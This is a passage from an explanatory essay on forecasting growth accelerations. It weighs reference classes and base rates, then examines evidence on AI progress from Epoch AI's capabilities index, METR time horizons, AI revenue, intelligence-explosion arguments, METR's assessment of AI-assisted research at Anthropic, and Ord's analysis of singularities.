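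If nothing outside the data suggests a start date, the analyst can choose one using today's data and test it only on data from later years. This test is reliable, but the analyst has to wait for the new data.

### The reference-class problem

The worked example took all of history since 10,000 BCE as its reference class, but a forecaster could choose a different one. *Base rates and reference classes* illustrates the choice with a forecast of whether France and the United States will have a military conflict in the next year. The two countries fought the undeclared Quasi-War at sea from 1798 to 1800, and a forecaster must decide whether that is still relevant.

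For growth, the choice of reference class can produce almost any probability. The table applies Sevilla and Erdil's rule to the first three classes and the observed yearly rate to the last.

| Reference class | Event | Record | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years since 10,000 BCE | Tenfold rise in world growth | 2 in 12,025 years | 1.6% |
| Doublings of world output since 10,000 BCE | Tenfold rise in world growth | 2 in 15.8 doublings | 33% |
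| Years at the technological frontier since about 1650 | Lasting increase in Philippon's yearly productivity gains | 2 in 376 years | 38% |
| Individual countries, 1957–1992 | Growth acceleration as defined by Hausmann and colleagues | 2.7% a year | 94% |

The philosopher Alan Hájek, one of the reviewers of Davidson's report, argued in 2007 that this problem affects every major theory of probability, not just theories based on frequencies. Any event belongs to many classes, and its probability usually differs from one class to another. In his view, the basic kind of probability is conditional. An acceleration has one probability given that this is a century since the start of farming, and another given that world output is about to double three or four times, but no probability apart from such conditions.

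Some classes can still be better than others under Hájek's argument. An older rule, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. The cases in a narrower class are more relevant, but there are fewer of them, and the narrowest possible class for the present century contains only the present century. Anyone using the rule therefore has to judge which differences matter.

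The causes of past accelerations are the best guide to that judgement. Most national accelerations were catch-up growth, and the world has no richer economy to catch up with, so the figure of 94% is irrelevant to a world acceleration. Philippon's breaks are more relevant because they happened at the frontier, but they were much smaller than a tenfold rise in growth. They are therefore a poor basis for forecasting growth of 20% a year, though a good one for forecasting another change like that of the 1930s.

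Comparing several classes can show which choices matter. In the worked example, doublings and births give nearly the same answer, so a forecaster doesn't need to choose between them. Using calendar years instead changes the answer enormously, so a forecaster has to give a reason for using them or not.

Agreement between classes is weaker evidence when they share cases. The 33% for doublings and the 38% for Philippon's breaks each rest on two events, and industrialisation is one of them in both. The range across classes depends on which ones someone happened to list, so it isn't a confidence interval. An average also depends on that list. Equal weights on the calendar and doublings clocks give 17%, but adding a second version of the calendar clock would lower the average to 12% without any new evidence.

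When a forecaster can't settle on one reference class, it may be more useful to ask how much evidence each prior would require. Raising a 33% prior to 90% requires a Bayes factor of about 18, while raising a 1.6% prior to 90% requires about 550. Two independent alarms from indicators as good as the one described above would give a combined Bayes factor of 81, enough for the first prior but not the second. Three would give 729, enough for both.

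## AI progress since 2023 measured against the record

People who call recent progress exceptional now usually mean progress in artificial intelligence. They claim that AI systems are improving faster than before and that this will soon speed up science and the whole economy. Test scores can help check the first claim. The second depends mostly on whether AI can take over research, including research on AI itself.

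### Combining many tests into one score

A benchmark is a set of test problems, such as coding tasks or science questions. A single benchmark makes a poor long-term record of progress because early models fail nearly all the problems and later ones soon solve nearly all of them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, therefore combines many benchmarks into one index. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, from Epoch AI, describes the index as using nearly 40 benchmarks. The website Globaia puts the number at more than 50 in November 2026.

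Epoch AI estimates the models and the benchmarks together. A model counts as more capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as harder if capable models do badly on it. The usual formula for this method, which comes from educational testing, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (capability − difficulty)))

Here k is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. A computer then searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as scores from other models link their tests.

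According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, a rate about 90% higher. The rate rose at roughly the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

From April 2024 to September 2026, the best score rose by about 39 points. At the earlier rate, that would have taken almost 5 years instead of 2.4, so AI was about 2.5 years ahead of its old trend. The lead grew to about 3 years in November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, the record that Globaia reports.

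This lead is far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial jump, but that test is poorly suited to a change in the growth rate. After a jump, the lead over the old trend stays the same if growth returns to its old rate. Here the lead has grown by about 0.9 years each year, and a lead growing at that rate takes more than 11 years to reach ten. Two and a half years is too short a time to show whether the faster growth will last. The burst of American income growth in 1995–2001 lasted longer and still faded.

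### What the index can't show

Epoch AI set the index's scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The index has no natural zero, so percentage gains on it are meaningless. A 15-point gain from 130 is 12%, but the same gain would be 50% if Epoch AI had assigned the two models 30 and 50 points. Converting the gain into years of earlier progress avoids this problem because the result doesn't depend on where the scale starts.

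This result still depends on treating every point as an equal step. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of chess programs. Over the same games, their ratings have risen roughly in a straight line while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. In the formula above, each extra point of capability also multiplies the odds of success on a given problem by a fixed factor. So measured in odds, AI progress was already exponential before 2024, and its growth rate then nearly doubled.

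Globaia claims that AI capability is "accelerating faster than any prior general-purpose technology on record". The index can't support this, because its points can't be compared with miles an hour or units of light. Where slopes can be compared, a doubling isn't remarkable. In Grace's records, the yearly gains in airspeed and land speed each rose at least eightfold.

The earlier rate of 8 points a year is also uncertain. Epoch AI's record begins in December 2021, when the best model was Google's GLaM, which scored 109 points with a 95% range of 89 to 116. If GLaM's true score was 89 and the score for April 2024 is right, the earlier rate was 16 points a year and there was no acceleration. If GLaM's true score was 116, the earlier rate was about 5 points a year and the rate has since tripled. Epoch AI fits its trend to several models, so its estimate is less uncertain than this range suggests,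 but it warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

Starting later creates a different problem. In the same table, the best score rose by only 1.5 points between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and April 2024. Using those 13 months as the baseline would make progress appear to have sped up more than tenfold.

To avoid picking a flattering curve, Epoch AI fitted several shapes to data from 2023 onwards and compared how well each predicted scores left out of the fit. This is much better than choosing a break by eye. Progress had clearly sped up on three of four measures, and two separate straight lines usually predicted the scores best. But the measures share many of the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. Epoch AI also acknowledges that assuming a single break is a simplification, since real accelerations may be more gradual.

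### Time horizons and the choice of start date

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures them in time, a scale with a real zero. It gives models tasks that take human experts from a few seconds to many hours, and records how long the experts need for each. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that treating tasks that take people longer as harder puts very different tests on one scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate, not how long the model itself works.

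Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but the doubling time depends on where the series begins. The table uses METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*. The last column shows how long a five-hour horizon would take to reach 167 hours, or one working month.

| Start of series | Doubling time | Growth per year | From five hours to a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 197 days | 3.6-fold | 2.7 years |
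| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 1.8 years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 1.2 years |

The steady fall in the doubling time is consistent with a real acceleration. However, two years of doubling every 89 days makes 8.2 doublings, and three years of doubling every 131 days makes 8.4. Taken literally, these figures leave only 0.2 doublings for 2023, or almost no growth. The comparison is rough because METR fits lines through many models, but Epoch AI's index shows the same pause after GPT-4. A series that starts at the end of a pause includes the rebound but not the pause, so it overstates the underlying pace.

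Later data don't settle the matter. With models up to April 2026, Globaia gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, almost the same as the January estimate. If horizons had kept doubling every 89 days, the new models should have shortened the estimate further. But METR also corrected its method in March, which cut some recent horizons by up to 20%.

The best models have also reached the limit of the test. Its longest tasks take people about 16 hours, and METR considers horizons beyond that unreliable. Near the limit there are few tasks that a strong model might fail, so one success or failure can move the estimate a lot. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but the upper end of the range was over 20 hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR thought the high upper figure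 was probably noise.

Whether the model appears to set a record also depends on the success rate required. When METR required 80% success instead of 50%, the same model's horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

Ord points out that a horizon could become infinite without anything dramatic happening. Suppose a system has a fixed chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of a task, and developers cut that chance from 8% to 6%, 4%, 2% and finally zero. The 50% horizon rises from about 8 hours to 11, 17 and 34, and then to infinity. This looks like a finite-time singularity on a chart, but the system has become perfectly reliable at only one kind of task and may still be unable to do others.

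### Looking for AI in economic growth

So far, growth in world output has not risen. The long productivity series described earlier end in 2019 or 2022, too early to show the effects of recent AI.

The strength of this evidence depends on the size of the effect we expect. If AI raised productivity growth by one percentage point, it might take 15 years of data to confirm the change statistically. If it made productivity grow ten times as fast, at more than 12% a year, one year of data would be enough. Normal growth is therefore good evidence that no such explosion has reached the economy yet, but very weak evidence that one isn't starting. If national accounts detect only 20% of accelerations this early, as in the earlier example, seeing no signal would lower a 30% probability of acceleration only to 28%.

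Slow adoption could also explain the missing signal. Globaia cites Stanford figures showing that use of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) is still in single digits in most business functions.

AI companies' revenue should respond earlier than national income. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that revenue at the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. He points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, with Anthropic making up more and more of the total. Such a shift can raise total growth even if neither company speeds up. For example, if a company growing 3.5-fold a year starts with 90% of revenue and one growing tenfold has the rest, total growth goes from 4.2-fold to 5.1-fold to 6.6-fold in three years.

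AI revenue can't keep growing this fast for more than a few years without a visible effect on economic statistics. If it were 0.1% of world output and grew eightfold in a year, the increase would equal 0.7% of output, and a second such year would add another 5.6%. Total output would rise by less than this, because some of the money would be diverted from other products.

### The case that this time is different

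MacAskill doubts that we live at the most influential time in history, but in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They take an inside view, basing their argument on what drives AI progress.

They estimate that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, while running a model of a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper. Companies could therefore run about 25 times as many copies each year as the year before. That is an increase of 2,400% a year, about 600 times the 4% or so by which human research effort grows.

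That ratio alone proves little, since almost any successful new industry grows far faster than the economy while it is small. The more important question is whether the growth continues once AI does as much research as people. Suppose AI now contributes a thousandth as much research as people do. If its contribution grew 25-fold a year, it would equal 2.5% of human research after one year, 63% after two and more than 15 times human research after three. On this view, AI should have very little effect on technology until shortly before its effect becomes very large.

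MacAskill and Moorhouse then estimate how much research a century in a decade would require. They use a formula that allows for discoveries becoming harder and for researchers duplicating each other's work:

growth of technology = constant × researchers^0.75 / technology^2.4

If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology growth settles at 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year, close to the historical rate of productivity growth. Raising that rate tenfold at once takes about 21.5 times as many researchers. Keeping it there requires their number to grow by 40% a year, or 29-fold in ten years. The total increase over the decade is about 620-fold. In the paper's conservative scenario, research effort rises ten-million-fold.

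This leaves a huge margin for error, but only if AI thinking can replace whatever else research needs, such as time for drug trials and equipment for laboratories. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress could come mainly from fields that need few experiments, and that AI could plan the remaining experiments far better. They also try a formula in which extra researchers run out of useful parallel work. Under that formula, ten million times the effort produces only slightly more than ten times the progress, even before accounting for discoveries becoming harder, and they concede that the case is no longer clear.

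They do at least identify the limit that would disappear, which is the number of human researchers. Anyone who thinks growth rises in rare steps should expect this from people who predict another step.

### Whether AI research already feeds on itself

AI could also speed up its own development, but a feedback loop isn't enough to make progress accelerate. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the first successful office photocopier must have helped the engineers who designed the next one, but the effect quickly died out. Progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles performance. They estimate a roughly even chance that AI software meets this condition.

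The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and three colleagues, found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

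On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's estimate of the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one as 1.9, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, so that AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8).

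Part of this may be Anthropic catching up with its rivals. When METR added other companies' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. Globaia explains that this lower figure is more accurate if Anthropic was behind in 2025, but too low if its rivals had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks.

Public scores are even less conclusive. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to September 2026, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 16 points a year, hardly more than before. Including Claude Fable 5.2, from November, raises the rate to about 19, so most of the apparent acceleration comes from one model. Similarly, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models could show a single step up at Claude Mythos, but that its unreleased models don't fit that pattern.

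Anthropic's employees report much larger gains, estimating in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR regarded this as very weak evidence, and had criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions. Faster individual work also doesn't speed up a whole project by the same factor. If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes 12 times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54%, of its original time, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa, a METR researcher, similarly argues that other parts of research can limit the benefit of faster coding.

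Parts of AI research still depend on people. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is much worse at choosing goals. METR likewise found that AI was mostly assisting researchers and could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the removal in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR adds that its measure may overstate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

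If the pace of AI progress has doubled, AI may have provided a one-off boost, as a better tool would, or there may be a feedback loop in which each improvement speeds up the next. A one-off boost would bring about two years' worth of progress at the old rate in 2027, while a feedback loop would bring four to five years' worth in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Globaia notes that METR's data fit both explanations.

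### Why rising growth rates need not lead to a singularity

Even if AI progress feeds on itself, it need not lead to a finite-time singularity, where a measure becomes infinite by a finite date. People often assume that such progress must follow the formula behind Kremer's and Roodman's curves, in which any lasting dependence of growth on size leads to a singularity, but Ord shows that this is a special feature of the formula. For example, if an AI measure grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on, its growth would speed up forever, yet the measure would be finite at every date.

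In his account, whether progress reaches a singularity depends on the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to the better one it helps build. If every generation takes at least a month, there can be at most twelve in a year. Each can bring an enormous improvement, but twelve finite improvements can't add up to infinity. A singularity requires infinitely many generations in a finite time, so they must keep getting shorter, fast enough that their total length stays finite. If they do, even the same small improvement in each generation is sufficient.

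Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Computers first take two years to double in speed. AI researchers running on those computers do the work, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Speed becomes infinite after four years. If building new chips always takes at least three months, the first four doublings still take 3.75 years in total. After that, speed doubles every three months, or 16-fold a year, which is extremely fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

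Ord thinks such a minimum generation time is very likely, because training a model takes months and developing a new way of making chips can take decades. He therefore finds it plausible that progress is exponential while people do the research, speeds up as AI takes over, settles into a faster exponential once the generation time can't fall further, and levels off near some limit on capability.

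On this path, someone who measured growth during the second phase would see rates rising and might predict a singularity. Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period can confirm a singularity or rule one out, because the outcome depends on how the loop behaves later. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which would show whether the loop was getting shorter. He also warns that AI research could become dangerously fast without a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stopped growing, each year would still bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.
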